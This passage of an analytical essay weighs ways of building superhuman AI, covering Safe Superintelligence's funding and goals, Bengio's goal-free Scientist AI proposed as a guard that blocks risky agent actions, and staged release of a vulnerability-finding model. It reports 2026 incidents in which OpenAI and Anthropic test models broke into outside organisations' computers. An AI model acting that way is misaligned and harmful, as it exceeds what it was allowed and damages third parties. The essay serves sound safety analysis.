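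Building superhuman AI directly doesn't remove the pressure to race either. A company without customers still needs investors, and if its rivals seem close to superintelligence, it may hurry to get there first. Secrecy would also mean fewer outsiders could notice a mistake.

Money is another difficulty. In November 2025, Sutskever said that SSI had raised $3 billion. He argued that this went further than it seemed, because other companies use much of their computing to serve customers and much of their staff's time to work on products. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. SSI's total funding has since grown to $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, according to a figure from The Economist that Singh cites, or to $7 billion according to Globes. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence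 gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI would also be able to use Nvidia's newest computing platform.

As of late November 2026, SSI doesn't appear to have released a model, three months after Globes reported that one might be days away. Outsiders can't tell whether the company has returned to its original plan or is running late.

Sutskever thinks companies should aim for a superintelligence that cares about all sentient life. He thinks this may be easier to achieve than care for people alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AI systems, so this goal might not keep people in control. Sutskever accepted that this goal might not be the best criterion. He also said it would help to cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, but he wasn't sure how.

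### Scientist AI

A purpose-built architecture could also improve safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it but have no goals of its own. They think the greatest danger comes from agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world.

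The design has two main parts. One produces theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. The system doesn't settle on one theory when several fit the data. Its developers would train it to explain what people write, rather than to imitate or please them.

Bengio and his colleagues want to use Scientist AI for scientific research, including research on AI safety, and as a guard on other AI systems. As a guard, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Suppose two theories fit what is known about a new chemical. One, with a probability of 90 per cent, implies that the chemical is harmless. The other, with a probability of 10 per cent, implies that releasing it would cause a disaster half the time. The overall risk of disaster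 is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. A guard with a limit of 1 per cent would block the release, while a system that relied only on the more likely theory would allow it.

Scientist AI is a form of direct design, because it could become far better than people at understanding the world without ever becoming a human-like worker. It would also avoid relying on trial and error with dangerous agents. But someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. The guard also needs a definition of harm and theories good enough to predict it. If none of its theories included a certain danger, it would give that danger a probability of zero.

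Many customers want AI that does things for them, so companies may prefer agents even if Scientist AI works. Using Scientist AI as a guard partly addresses this, since companies could still sell agents. But a rival without a guard could offer a faster product that refused less often.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into the computers of outside organisations. OpenAI paused part of its training in August, then paused more widely in September after further incidents.

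These events fit Patel's argument in some ways. They showed that the models could do serious damage and go beyond what their developers intended, before the models were capable enough to do irreversible damage. Because the companies disclosed the incidents, outside researchers could study some of them, and other developers could look for similar faults in their own systems.

But the break-ins happened during testing, so they are better evidence for working with weaker systems than for releasing them. A company building superhuman AI directly would also have to train and test weaker versions along the way. It might see the same failures, but it would have less reason to tell anyone. A failure inside its own network would be easier to keep secret than a break-in at another organisation.

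Years of experience with earlier models didn't prevent the break-ins, and the measures OpenAI took in August didn't prevent the later incidents. Learning from use is less reliable when capability is rising, because by the time developers have corrected one model's faults, the next model may be able to do things those corrections don't cover.

Companies can also release one model in stages, starting with the users they trust most. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that in November 2026, OpenAI gave a model that finds and exploits security flaws to a small group of vetted customers. It planned to offer the model to more approved customers over the following weeks. OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun to release fixes. The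 researchers had also sent 304 critical findings about Linux to its maintainers, with proposed fixes.

Giving defenders the model before everyone else gives them a head start. A company planning to build superhuman AI directly could do the same with its first release. The head start lasts only until someone else builds a similar model and is less careful with it. OpenAI says attempts to misuse AI are increasing.

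None of this shows how a straight shot would have gone, because nobody has completed one to compare with the history of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company free of commercial pressure might have spent longer on security and avoided the break-ins. It might also have gone on to build a much more capable model without learning from them. A different design might have failed in different ways or less often. The lack of reported incidents at SSI is weak evidence that it is safe, because hardly anyone outside the company knows what it has built or how it tests its systems.
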